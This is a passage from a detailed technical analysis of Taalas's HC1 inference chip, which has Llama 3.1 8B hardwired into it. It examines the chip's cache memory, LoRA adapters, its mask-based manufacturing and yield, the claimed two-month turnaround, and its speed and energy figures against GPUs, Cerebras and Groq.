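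Wang and colleagues also seem to rely on a compact cache, although they describe theirs as 16-bit. They report that the cache holds about 4,000 tokens in 288 MB of SRAM, which it shares with adapters. A 16-bit cache of that length would need more than 500 MB for the eight-billion-parameter Llama.

A longer context also slows the chip down, because there is more cache to read for each token. In the ROMA simulations, a Llama model with three billion parameters generates 31,800 tokens per second with an empty cache and 24,600 with 1,000 tokens in it. The eight-billion-parameter model generates 24,100 tokens per second with an empty cache and more than 10,000 with 4,000 tokens in it. Taalas measured the HC1's 17,000 tokens per second with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, so the figure doesn't show how fast the chip is when its context window is nearly full.

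A trained cache could make better use of the space. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) describes a method for documents that many requests refer to. A model generates questions and answers about the document, which are used to train a small set of keys and values to replace the full cache. Hazy Research reports the same quality with 38.6 times less memory. At that ratio, the cache for a 128,000-token document would shrink from 16.8 GB to about 435 MB, which might just fit on an HC1. The training would have to happen beforehand on other hardware, and the method doesn't help with long conversations that are new each time. Taalas has not announced support for it.

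### Several users at once

Each user needs a separate cache. Two full context windows at 16 bits would take 1.6 GB, which is more than the HC1's limit. A commenter in the Hacker News thread guessed that the chip has enough SRAM for a single user's context. This is plausible if that user has the full 6,144 tokens, but the same memory could hold caches for six users with 1,024 tokens each.

The HC1 has less need than a GPU to serve several users at once. It generates a 500-token answer in about 30 milliseconds, so it can finish one user's answer before starting the next without anyone noticing the wait. When the first user sends another message, the chip has to process their conversation again or load a saved copy of their cache. If the card has a 16-lane PCIe 4.0 connection, which carries about 32 GB per second, loading a full 8-bit cache would take 13 milliseconds. The chip could generate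 more than 200 tokens in that time.

Serving one user at a time probably leaves most of the chip idle. Each layer's weights have a fixed place in the ROM, so while a token is in layer 5, the ROM for the other 31 layers is unused. If each layer also has its own arithmetic circuits, the chip could work like an assembly line, processing tokens from 32 users at once, one in each layer. Total output could then approach 32 times the speed for one user.

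But the chip would also need a separate cache for each of the 32 users. Even the impossible 1.1 GB would leave each user 34 MB, enough for about 260 tokens at 16 bits or 530 at 8 bits. Dayo, Drewes and colleagues (2026) note that batching can't combine the reads of these caches, since each user's must be read separately. With the weights hardwired, the caches therefore become the main limit on how many people can share an HC1.

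### How an adapter works

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Normally, a layer multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*. An adapter adds a correction from two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*:

output = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, *A* reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and *B* expands those 16 into 4,096 corrections. Together, *A* and *B* have 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many as *W*. During training, a GPU adjusts only *A* and *B*.

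On a GPU, an operator can multiply *B* by *A*, add the result to *W* and run the model as if it had no adapter. The HC1 can't do this because *W* is part of its wiring, so it has to compute *Wx* from the ROM and *B*(*Ax*) from the SRAM, then add the two.

Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has seven large tables of weights. A rank-16 adapter covering all of them in all 32 layers has about 42 million weights and takes 84 MB at 16 bits. It adds only about 42 million multiplications per token to the roughly seven billion that the layers already require. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, raising the rank from 16 to 64 lengthens prefill by less than 5% and barely affects decode.

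Memory is the greater cost, since adapters and the cache share the SRAM. At equal precision, each additional unit of rank takes as much space as 40 tokens of context:

| Adapter rank | Weights | Size at 16 bits | Equivalent context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21 million | 42 MB | 320 tokens |
| 16 | 42 million | 84 MB | 640 tokens |
| 64 | 168 million | 336 MB | 2,560 tokens |

At 16 bits, a rank-64 adapter and a 6,144-token cache would together exceed 1.1 GB, so an operator who wants a large adapter may have to accept a shorter context. A rank-16 adapter would load over the same PCIe connection in about 3 milliseconds, so a server could keep hundreds of them in ordinary memory and swap in one for each customer. Apple already uses many adapters with one base model on its devices, according to Wang and colleagues.

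### What adapters can change

No matter how it is trained, a rank-16 adapter can only add a mixture of the 16 columns of *B* to a table's output. The output has 4,096 numbers, so the adapter can move it in only 16 of 4,096 independent directions. This can be enough to change the tone of the answers, teach the model a fixed output format or make it better at a narrow task such as sorting customer emails. Both ROM proposals from 2025 include adapters for this kind of specialisation.

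An adapter on top of the fixed weights can't add layers, widen them or replace the attention mechanism, and it can't lengthen the context window, which depends on SRAM. A small adapter also can't turn the old base model into a new one, because the two usually differ in nearly all their weights and in far more than 16 directions per table. In The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* (2026), a contractor who has worked on fine-tuning for Taalas writes that large adapters offer "endless possibilities", even with an old Llama, but these limits make that an overstatement.

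Adapters may recover some of the accuracy that the HC1 loses by storing its weights at three and six bits. With a method called QLoRA, engineers train the adapter on top of a quantized model, so it learns to compensate for the rounding errors that matter most for the task. It can't correct all of them, because the errors are spread across far more directions than the adapter can adjust. A customer would have to train the adapter with the HC1's own rounded weights to get this benefit. An adapter trained on the standard 16-bit Llama should still run, but it would have been trained for a slightly different model.

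New facts are harder to add. When a user in the Hacker News thread asked the chatbot for the newest restaurants in New York, it listed openings from 2022 and 2023. A company could train an adapter on more recent information, but would have to retrain it whenever the facts changed. Looking up current facts and putting them in the prompt is usually simpler, though they take up part of a context window of about 6,000 tokens.

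Neither Bajic nor The Weekly Kaitchup reports results from an adapter running on the HC1 or gives a maximum rank. The claim that the chip supports adapters is still credible, because the KV cache already requires rewritable memory and circuits that multiply by its contents.

### Codebooks and layer maps

XPU.pub argues that a Taalas chip could also run post-trained or fine-tuned versions of the model hardwired into it, because an operator can load new values into the codebook when the chip starts or while it runs. This could work whether the memory cells select precomputed products or the chip reads each stored bit and then multiplies in separate logic, which is how Pai understands the Taalas design.

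Updates are limited because many weights share each value. Suppose two weights both point to entry 5, which is 0.020, but they should be 0.021 and 0.018 in a later version of the model. The operator can change entry 5, but both weights will change to the same new value. If each of the 224 large tables in Llama's layers had one codebook with eight entries, a new version could adjust only 1,792 numbers, compared with 42 million in a rank-16 adapter.

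Smaller groups of weights would give more control but need much more memory. With 16-bit entries, a separate eight-entry codebook for every 128 weights would take 128 bits, or one bit per weight. For eight billion weights, that comes to 1 GB, nearly the upper limit on the HC1's SRAM.

A new codebook also can't change which entry a weight points to. Pai found that weights can change entries even without further training. He rounded the published high-precision weights of a Microsoft model with about two billion parameters to −1, 0 or 1, and about 32 million of the results differed from Microsoft's own rounded release. He regards his version as a near twin of Microsoft's model. A further trained version would probably move many more weights to a different entry, and each of those would need new wiring. Reloadable codebooks therefore look more useful for fine adjustments, such as rescaling a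 table, than for reproducing a new release.

Layer maps would control how data moves between parts of the chip. XPU.pub thinks that Taalas builds its chips from standard tiles, such as arrays of multipliers, with switches between them. The chip would load a map at start-up to set the switches, which determine which tiles form a layer and in what order the layers run. An operator might change the map to skip a layer, for example. But minor releases of a model usually keep its structure and change its weights, so a new map alone would not be enough to update the chip.

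XPU.pub doesn't explain how it arrived at this account or cite a case in which a Taalas chip has run a later version of its model. *Exstill* lists only low-rank adapters as a way to adjust an HC1 before the next chip is made. The processor it proposes could instead load new weights for any model with the same structure. If Taalas uses layer maps, they may matter more before manufacture, when engineers have to fit a new model onto a chip whose transistors are already in place.

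## How do a model's weights become a working chip in two months?

Taalas designs its transistors once and then changes only two layers of wiring for each new model. Bajic writes in the company's launch post that Taalas can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months. An ordinary chip takes much longer, mostly because its makers have to design, check and print every layer from scratch.

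### How factories make a conventional chip

Engineers first describe in code what the chip should do. Software translates this description into logic gates, places them on the chip and routes the wires between them. For a large processor, this work takes a team of engineers one to three years. They spend much of that time simulating the circuit to find logical errors, checking that signals arrive on time and confirming that the layout follows the factory's rules, such as the minimum spacing between wires.

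They then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. The layout is a file of shapes sorted by layer, usually in the GDS II format. A mask shop turns the shapes into photomasks. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, the most advanced processes have more than 60 printed layers, each with its own mask.

To print a layer, the factory coats a wafer (a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across) with a light-sensitive film, shines light through the mask and etches the pattern into the material underneath. It makes the transistors first, then the metal layers above them, finishing each layer before starting the next. A common rule of thumb is 1 to 1.5 days per mask, so a chip with 60 to 70 masks takes 60 to 105 days. Workers then cut the wafer into chips, mount each one in a package that connects it to a circuit board, and test it.

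A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Set To Finalize First Custom Chip Design This Year* says a typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months to produce a finished chip, unless the customer pays much more for faster manufacturing. Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters* adds that the chip may not work the first time, in which case the company has to find the fault and tape out again. Small customers may have to wait longer. A researcher at Arizona State University reports a wait of 12 to 15 months in Synopsys' *Solving Systems Problems with DIY Silicon*.

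Masks account for a large part of the cost. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a hardwired version of GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and estimated in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* that a full set of masks for a 5-nanometre process costs about $30 million. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet lithography, whose masks cost five to eight times as much as those for older optical lithography. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the HC1 on its older 6-nanometre process, so Taalas's masks should cost less.

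### From weights to mask patterns

Taalas has described the beginning and end of its workflow but little of the middle. EDACafe (2024) reported that the company aimed to automate the whole path from a deep learning model to silicon. The best public guide to the undisclosed steps is Pai's open-source tool, which does the same job for much smaller chips in a 130-nanometre process.

The work starts when Taalas receives the trained weights. Bajic writes that the company chose Llama 3.1 8B for its first chip because the model is small and openly available, which kept the logistics simple.

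Next, the engineers quantize the weights. Taalas has not said how it decides which of the HC1's weights get six bits instead of three. Presumably it measures which tables lose the most accuracy from rounding, and it may train the model further to recover some of that loss. The engineers must finish this work before anyone makes a mask, because any loss of quality they miss is then permanent, except for what an adapter can correct. The HC2's 4-bit format could shorten this step, because some models, including GPT-oss, already come with 4-bit weights.

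Software then has to assign each weight to a cell in an array whose size and position are fixed. Pai's tool cuts each table into blocks and fills any gaps at the edges with zeros, which on the chip are cells connected to nothing. How much space this wastes depends on the model, so a base chip will suit some models better than others. If the blocks had 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, for example, Llama's tables of 4,096 by 14,336 weights would fill 56 blocks exactly, while GPT-oss's tables of 2,880 by 2,880 would each need nine blocks and leave 12% of the cells empty. Taalas seems to have some freedom in fitting a model to the chip, because its two custom layers reportedly set both the weights and the path data takes through the chip.

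The last step before manufacturing is to turn the assignment into a pattern. Pai's tool writes each block as a text file with one character per cell (plus, minus or zero), and a second program places the vias to match. The HC1 has eight billion weights with at least eight possible values each, but the principle would be the same. Software would look up each weight, and no engineer would have to draw anything. Pai ran two sets of weights through this process, and both layouts passed the standard manufacturing checks. The Daily Pac's *Taalas is replacing programmable GPUs* (2026) reports that Taalas's software generates a chip design in roughly a week, but the company's launch post does not include that figure.

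Automated designs still need checking. Pai found three short circuits by comparing each hand-assembled structure with a diagram of its transistors. They broke no layout rule, and the usual chip-level checks could not detect them. In the HC1, such faults would mostly be in the base design, so Taalas would have to find them only once. For later models, mistakes in the mapping are the bigger danger. If the software swapped two tables, every chip would contain the same useless model, and Taalas would have to pay for new masks. The company can guard against this by simulating the mapped chip and checking that its results match the quantized model's exactly, as they should in a digital design.

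| Step | Disclosed or inferred |
|---|---|
| Taalas receives the trained weights | Disclosed |
| Engineers quantize them | Disclosed for the HC1, except for the method |
| Software maps them to the fixed array | Inferred from the shared base design |
| Software generates the custom mask patterns | Inferred from the shared base design and the stated aim of automation |
| TSMC prints two custom metal layers | Disclosed |
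| The wafers are already part-finished when the weights arrive | Inferred |
| A plant packages and tests the chips | Inferred from ordinary practice |
| The chips go onto PCI Express cards | Disclosed |

### Two layers out of how many?

In February 2026, Bajic told Max Cherney of Reuters that Taalas makes a nearly complete chip of roughly 100 layers, then finishes it by customising two of the metal layers. Chips of this class have about 15 metal layers, so AI Central was wrong to report "roughly 100 metal interconnect layers". Bajic's number is closer to a count of masks, although Liu and colleagues need only 70 for their more advanced process. He may have been rounding up or counting other process steps. The two custom layers are about 13% of the metal layers but only 2% or 3% of everything the factory has to print.

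Changing two layers could also require more than two masks, because vias and the wires they connect have separate masks, and factories sometimes split a very fine pattern across several masks. Pai takes the change to be two masks in total. If the weights are stored in the positions of vias, one of the two is probably a via mask.

The custom layers are more plausibly in the middle of the chip's metal layers than at the top, where The Daily Pac places them. Even if the HC1 contained nothing but weights, each would have a square about 320 nanometres wide, and the highest wires on such a chip are too coarse for this, at several hundred nanometres apart. Liu and colleagues put their weights in the eighth to eleventh metal layers, where optical lithography can print wires 80 to 90 nanometres apart in one exposure. A 320-nanometre square has room for about four such wires in each direction, which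 gives up to 16 crossings where a via could go. But the HC1 also needs room for SRAM and arithmetic, so its cells must be smaller, and Taalas may have had to use lower layers.

### What the shared base saves

The design by Liu and colleagues spreads one model over 16 chips, which share 60 of their 70 masks. Based on the study's totals, the shared masks cost about $27.7 million and each chip's ten custom masks cost about $2.3 million. The custom masks are cheap because none needs extreme ultraviolet light. At the same average price, two masks would cost less than half a million dollars. Taalas might pay less because its process is older, or more if its custom layers are finer than average.

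The study also estimates one-time costs of $38 million for a first hardwired Llama with eight billion parameters. That looks too high for a chip on an older process, because Bajic says Taalas had spent $30 million in total by the launch of the HC1, which had to cover a team of 24 as well as the masks.

Sharing a base also means most of the engineering happens only once. The transistors, power supply, clock signals and outside connections stay the same for every model. Moving a via can slightly change the electrical load on a wire, so the engineers have to check that the circuit is fast enough for the worst possible arrangement of weights. After that, they shouldn't need to repeat the timing analysis for each new model.

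### Are part-finished wafers waiting for the weights?

Because the custom layers come late in production, TSMC could process wafers up to that point and store them before the model exists. Chip companies already do this on a small scale, holding back some wafers before the metal layers are added so that they can fix a bug by changing the wiring instead of starting again from bare silicon. Liu and colleagues propose doing the same for new versions of a hardwired model.

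Taalas has not said whether it keeps such a stock. Cherney's description of a nearly complete chip suggests that it does, but could also refer to a nearly complete design. The timing offers a better clue. Suppose that preparing the weights and patterns takes the week reported by The Daily Pac, that making the custom masks takes another, and that packaging, testing and mounting take two. At 1 to 1.5 days per mask, the schedule would be:

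| Work | From bare wafers (60–70 masks) | From stored wafers (10–20 masks left) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and mask patterns | 7 days | 7 days |
| Custom masks | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wafer processing | 60–105 days | 10–30 days |
| Packaging, testing and mounting | 14 days | 14 days |
| Total | 88–133 days | 38–58 days |

Two months is realistic if Taalas starts with stored, part-finished wafers. If it started with bare wafers, TSMC would have only about 32 days to build the whole stack and would have to complete roughly two masks a day, which would be exceptionally fast even for a customer paying extra. So if Taalas really goes from weights to cards in two months, it almost certainly uses part-finished wafers.

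One reader in a Hacker News discussion under a comment by dust42 was very sceptical that anyone could get advanced chips made on arbitrary two-month schedules. The objection has some force because a factory tries to keep its machines full and may not have a slot free when the masks arrive. It is weaker for the HC1 than for a chip that needs TSMC's newest production lines.

### Gate arrays and structured ASICs

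Companies such as LSI Logic built a business on this idea in the 1980s. They made and stocked gate arrays, which were wafers covered with identical transistors not yet connected into a particular circuit. A customer supplied a wiring pattern, and the factory added it in the last few layers. Liu and colleagues call their design a "sea of neurons", after a type of gate array known as a sea of gates.

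Gate arrays lost customers to custom chips and FPGAs. A custom layout was better for customers who needed large numbers of chips, because it had no unused transistors and was therefore smaller and faster. Customers who needed only a few chips turned to FPGAs, whose logic engineers can reconfigure electrically, without masks.

Rising mask costs revived the idea in the early 2000s as the structured ASIC (an ASIC is a chip customised for one use). The base now included finished blocks such as memory and input-output circuits, and the customer changed a few layers of wiring to connect them. LSI Logic sold RapidChip and Altera sold HardCopy. But FPGAs kept improving, and fully custom chips remained better at high volume. Customers still had to design and verify their own logic, which often cost more than they saved on masks. LSI Logic gave up RapidChip after a few years, although another supplier,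 eASIC, lasted until Intel bought it in 2018.

Taalas avoids some of these problems. Its customers bring a finished model and have no logic to design. The array also wastes little space because every cell can hold a weight of any value, whereas a gate array usually left some gates unused. FPGAs aren't much of a rival either, because they keep their configuration in SRAM, which takes up too much space for a language model.

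The flexible competitor this time is the GPU, which can run a new model on the day it is released. Taalas also has the old weakness that a base chip only suits designs of roughly the right size and shape. A model that is much too small wastes silicon, and one that is too large needs several chips or a new base.

### Yield on an 815-square-millimetre chip

Every wafer has some defects, such as a dust particle that breaks a wire. The larger the chip, the more likely it is to contain one. If defects fall at random, then

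share of chips without a defect = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 63 chips the size of the HC1. Taalas has not published its yield, but the formula gives a range:

| Defects per cm² | Perfect 100 mm² chips | Perfect 815 mm² chips | Perfect 815 mm² chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 42 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% | 28 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 12 |

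About 0.1 is a reasonable guess for a mature process of this kind, so more than half of the chips would have at least one defect. Throwing them all away would more than double the silicon cost of each working chip.

Makers of large GPUs face the same odds and sell many imperfect chips with the faulty cores switched off. The HC1 can't simply switch off part of its ROM, because each part holds a different piece of the model. SRAM is usually repaired by redirecting data from a broken row to a spare one. This doesn't work for ROM, because the spare row would have to contain the broken row's weights, and the masks are made before anyone knows which row will break.

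Many defects may not matter, though. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about nine in ten of the faulty chips have only one or two. A defect that hits a single ROM cell changes one weight out of eight billion, which is very unlikely to noticeably affect a model whose weights have all been rounded to a few bits already. A broken output line is more serious, because it removes one of the thousands of numbers that a table produces. A fault in the control circuits could ruin the whole chip.

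The adapter circuits, which add *B*(*Ax*) to a table's output, could repair a broken line. If output number 700 is dead, *A* can hold the missing row of weights and *B* can send the result to position 700. This restores the output up to rounding and uses one unit of the adapter's rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the repair takes 16 KB of SRAM at 16 bits per value, an eighth of what one token adds to the KV cache. Each repaired chip would need its own small file of corrections. The same method could fix a dead input line, while spare rows or a shorter context window could compensate for faulty SRAM.

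Taalas has not said which of these methods, if any, it uses. If they let the chip tolerate or repair defects in half its area, the share of usable chips at 0.1 defects per square centimetre would rise from 44% to 67%. Liu and colleagues leave spare circuits and error-correcting codes to future work. Such codes detect and fix wrong bits as a memory reads them out, so they would be hard to use in the HC1 if, as outsiders infer, its cells output only the results of multiplications and never the stored bits.

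### Production without HBM

A GPU with HBM needs more work after the wafer is finished. The manufacturer mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin base with very fine wiring, and then attaches the assembly to a package. This takes time and specialised equipment, and a bad connection can waste a good processor and several expensive memory stacks.

TBPN Digest's *Taalas raises $169M to embed AI models directly into silicon* (2026), a summary of an interview with Bajic, reports that the HC1 has no interposer or stacked chips and runs in an ordinary air-cooled server. A plant can therefore put the single chip in a conventional package, test it and mount it on a card. Taalas also doesn't need HBM or advanced packaging, which are in short supply.

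Leaving out HBM also saves room on the chip itself. Liu and colleagues hardwire the weights but keep HBM for long conversations. On each of their chips, the circuits that connect to this memory take up 52 of 827 square millimetres and use 63 of 308 watts.

The simpler package probably explains part of the gap between the two months Taalas advertises and the roughly six that Cherney gives for Nvidia's Blackwell. The Next Web's article on the AMD deal, *‘No one-size-fits-all’*, attributes the whole difference to the two metal layers. But a GPU that needs HBM would take longer to assemble even if its wafers were equally far along.

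### Evidence for the two-month figure

The two-month claim comes from Taalas, and published versions of it cover different amounts of work. In his launch post, Bajic counts two months from receiving the model to finished hardware. The Next Platform reports that customers go from weights to working PCI Express cards in the same time. Cherney says TSMC needs about two months for fabrication alone. If that is accurate, the other steps bring the total closer to three months, and TSMC could also be starting from bare wafers and working quickly.

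A fair test of the two-month claim requires a second model on the same base, because Taalas was still developing the base when it made the Llama 3.1 8B chip. Meta released that model in July 2024, and Taalas presented the finished chip 19 months later. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Taalas emerges from stealth*, the company had planned to tape out its first language model chip in the third quarter of 2024 and supply early customers in the first quarter of 2025, so it was about a year late.

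Bajic expected to have one, a mid-sized reasoning model, in Taalas's labs in spring 2026. There is no public sign that it was finished. In August, SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) called the HC1 Taalas's first test chip, and Jon Peddie Research's *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference* called it the first technology demonstrator. When AMD announced the purchase, it gave no turnaround time or number of models. On November 20, LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) still introduced Taalas as the developer of the HC1.

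That leaves one model known to have become a chip, with no published dates for when its weights went in or when the first cards came out. Taalas seems to have regarded the two-month schedule as unproven at launch, since TBPN Digest reports that the company offered its public Llama service partly to demonstrate the cycle time. The first model on the HC2 won't be a clean test of the schedule either, because that chip needs a new base. Bajic said in the same interview that Taalas used AI only lightly to design the HC1 but was trying to have it do as much of the HC2's design as possible. This could shorten the years of work that precede the two-month process.

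## How fast and efficient is the first chip, and how good are its answers?

The HC1 is still the only chip for which Taalas has published measured results. TSMC makes it on its 6-nanometre N6 process, and it has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres. Bajic told The Next Platform that one card uses about 200 watts. A server with ten cards and two ordinary processors uses 2,500 watts. The Weekly Kaitchup gives about 250 watts per card, which may be the server's power divided by ten.

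Taalas tested the chip with 1,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. It generated 16,960 tokens per second for one user, according to Notebookcheck's *Taalas HC1* (2026), so each answer took about 59 milliseconds.

### Who measured the rivals

Taalas published this result in a bar chart beside five competing systems. According to the note under the chart on its product page, Taalas tested the HC1 and Nvidia's B200 itself and took the H200 figure from Nvidia. The speeds of Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, another American maker of AI chips, come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services.

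| System | Tokens/s per user | Measured by | Time for 1,000 tokens | HC1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 | 16,960 | Taalas | 0.06 s | |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis | 0.5 s | 9× |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis | 1.1 s | 19× |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis | 1.6 s | 28× |
| Nvidia B200 | 353 | Taalas | 2.8 s | 48× |
| Nvidia H200 | 230 | Nvidia | 4.3 s | 74× |

Press reports disagree about the speed of Nvidia's B200. Notebookcheck gives 353 tokens per second, while ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* puts it at 594. (heise online's figure of 230 is for a different GPU, the H200.) ITdaily probably mistook Groq's bar for the B200's, since other reports put Groq at about 600. Its figure is also above the B200's limit of 500 tokens per second with 16-bit weights, so 353 is more likely to be right.

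The chart's note doesn't give the precision of the weights. The two Nvidia results are 71% and 77% of the limits for 16-bit weights, so those tests probably used the original 16-bit model, while the HC1 runs a version with 3-bit and 6-bit weights. A B200 would also run faster with fewer bits per weight. At 353 tokens per second, it takes 2.8 milliseconds per token and spends two of them reading the weights. If the other 0.8 milliseconds stayed the same, 4-bit weights would raise the B200's speed to about 750 tokens per second and cut the HC1's lead from 48-fold to 23-fold.

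Much of that remaining time is probably software overhead. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) compare their Exstill chip design with Nvidia's B300, the successor to the B200, in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*. They ran Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the B300 with widely used serving software. Each token took 2.15 milliseconds, about 1.7 of which had nothing to do with memory traffic. They estimate that carefully tuned software would roughly halve their chip's advantage over the GPU.

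NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* describes a tuned server with eight B200s that generates more than 1,000 tokens per second for one user. Maverick has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token, twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B has in total. The same server should therefore generate at least 1,000 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B. That would make the HC1 at most 17 times faster, though it is a single chip and the server uses eight.

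The figures from Artificial Analysis have a different problem. Artificial Analysis tests commercial services, whose operators decide how many customers share a machine, whereas Taalas ran the HC1 in its own laboratory and could give one user the whole chip.

### How Cerebras and Groq use SRAM

Cerebras makes each chip from an entire wafer. AI Central's *Hardwired* gives the chip's capacity as 44 GB of SRAM, enough for Llama's 16 GB of 16-bit weights with plenty of room for users' caches. The chip can load any model that fits. In its 2024 launch announcement on TechPowerUp, Cerebras advertised 1,800 tokens per second on Llama 3.1 8B and said its service used 16-bit numbers throughout. The 1,936 tokens per second in Taalas's comparison is only slightly higher.

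Cerebras's speed is probably limited by the time it takes to move intermediate results across the wafer and to wait for each step to finish before the next begins. Memory bandwidth can't be the limit, because the company advertises 21,000 TB/s for its current wafer, which would be enough to read the model more than a million times a second. The HC1 has to work through the same chain of steps, but on a chip with less than 2% of the wafer's area.

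Groq uses many ordinary-sized chips instead. Each has little SRAM, so a model must be split across enough chips to hold its weights, and the numbers computed for each token pass from one chip to the next. Nvidia, which has licensed Groq's technology, now sells a rack called the Groq 3 LPX with 256 such chips, each with 500 MB of SRAM. Llama 3.1 8B would fill 16 of them at eight bits per weight.

The newer LPX rack is far faster than the Groq service in Taalas's chart. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite an Artificial Analysis measurement of 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, Google's 31-billion-parameter model, with 100,000 tokens of context. If each token takes one full pass through the model, the rack applies about 105 trillion weights per second for a single user, compared with about 136 trillion for the HC1. The LPX therefore comes close to the HC1's rate while running a much larger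 model with a far longer context, but it needs at least 64 chips to hold that model.

### Readings from the public demo

Anyone can try the HC1 through Taalas's chatbot, which shows its speed under each answer. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports nearly 20,000 tokens per second for "what is 2+2?" and 15,000 to 16,000 for ordinary questions. When asked for a 100-page book, the chatbot produced a 14-chapter outline in 0.064 seconds. ITdaily saw 15,735 tokens per second, close to heise online's reading.

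These readings are about 7% below the advertised speed, close enough to make the claim credible, but they aren't independent measurements because the counter belongs to Taalas. ITdaily's answer had 256 words, or roughly 340 tokens, and took 0.031 seconds. That works out at about 11,000 tokens per second, which is lower than the speed ITdaily reported. Perhaps the time includes reading the prompt and the reported speed doesn't.

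An outsider could measure the chip's speed by timing long answers through Taalas's programming interface, but few people can get access. API Evangelist's profile *Taalas*, last scored in November 2026, reports that the company has closed applications because of high demand. In February, heise online found no independent benchmarks of the chip. Nine months later, Manohararajah and Thangarasa tested the quality of the chip's answers but still had to use Taalas's own figure for its speed.

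### Energy per token

Dividing a card's power by its speed gives its energy per token:

200 watts ÷ 17,000 tokens per second ≈ 12 millijoules

A tenth of the server's power is 250 watts, which gives 15 millijoules. Both figures assume that the card draws its stated power while serving one user.

A GPU serving one user needs several hundred times as much energy per token. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the energy that an Nvidia H100, the predecessor of the H200, uses to run Llama 3.1 8B with 16-bit weights. Each output token took 4.03 joules with one user, 0.29 joules with 16 users and 0.091 joules with 64.

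Larger batches on newer GPUs do better still. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists the latest results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that fixes the model, the task and the minimum accuracy. In those results, a server with eight B300s generates 171,114 tokens per second on Llama 3.1 8B. Ten HC1 cards, each serving one user at a time, would generate about 170,000. If the GPU server draws 14 kilowatts, as is typical for its class, it uses 82 millijoules per token, compared with 15 for the HC1 server.

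| System | Users | Energy per token | Compared with HC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 card | 1 | 12 mJ | |
| H100 | 1 | 4,030 mJ | 340× |
| H100 | 16 | 290 mJ | 25× |
| H100 | 64 | 91 mJ | 8× |
| Server with eight B300s | Large batch | 82 mJ | 6× (HC1 server: 15 mJ) |

The HC1's advantage therefore shrinks from about 340-fold to about sixfold, and the true figure may be lower. The MLPerf task is to summarise news articles, which are several times as long as the summaries, so the GPUs spend part of their energy reading prompts, while the HC1 calculation covers only writing the answer.

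Theoretical estimates of GPU energy use are lower. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates 25 millijoules per output token for a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters, only about twice the HC1's figure. This estimate depends only on the number of parameters and ignores differences in memory traffic, so it is best read as an optimistic limit for a GPU with a very large batch.

A GPU's energy use also depends on the length of the answer. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) measured H100 and H200 GPUs and found that longer answers can lower the energy per token while raising the total for the request. An efficiency figure for a GPU is therefore of little use without the batch size and the lengths of the prompt and answer.

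Batching also slows each user's output. In MLPerf's interactive test, which allows at most 30 milliseconds per token, the eight B300s generate 129,168 tokens per second. That is about 16,000 per GPU, nearly the same as one HC1, but a user may receive as few as 33 tokens per second, compared with 17,000 on the HC1.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa therefore multiply the energy per token by the time between tokens. When they went from one user to sixteen on the B300, the energy per token fell from 994 to 347 millijoules, but the time between tokens rose from 2.15 to 6.35 milliseconds. The product hardly changed, so by this measure batching doesn't close the gap with the HC1. That matters to someone talking to a voice assistant, who benefits from the speed, but less to a company summarising a million documents overnight, which cares mostly about the total energy.

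### How much can one chip produce in total?

Taalas has not published how many users the HC1 can serve at once, or its total output when it serves several. If the chip can process tokens from different users in different layers at the same time, its total output could be well above 17,000 tokens per second. With eight users and the same power, for example, the energy per token would fall to about 1.5 millijoules, and the HC1 would again use far less energy per token than a batched GPU.

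Taalas's cost estimate suggests that the card's total output is not many times higher than 17,000 tokens per second. The Weekly Kaitchup gives the estimate as about $0.0075 per million tokens. A card that generates 17,000 tokens per second all year produces 536 billion tokens, which would cost about $4,000 at that rate. Electricity would account for only about $200 of this, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the card could serve 32 users at full speed, a year's output would cost nearly $130,000, which is implausible for one card with a simple chip. The estimate makes more sense if the card handles roughly one user at a time, though Taalas has not explained what the estimate includes.

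### Twenty times cheaper to build?

Bajic claims that the HC1 is nearly ten times faster than the state of the art, costs 20 times less to build and uses ten times less power. He doesn't name the system he compares it with. CNX Software and Notebookcheck take it to be Cerebras, while heise online reads the cost and power claims as a comparison with GPUs.

The speed claim fits only a comparison with Cerebras, since the HC1 is 48 times as fast as the B200. The 20-fold cost claim fits a GPU better. If a 6-nanometre wafer costs about $10,000, a common outside estimate, and yields 28 to 42 usable HC1s, each chip costs roughly $240 to $360 before packaging. Twenty times that is $4,800 to $7,100, about what outside analysts think Nvidia pays to produce a B200. A Cerebras chip uses a whole wafer made on a more expensive process, so its silicon alone should cost well over 28 times as much as an HC1.

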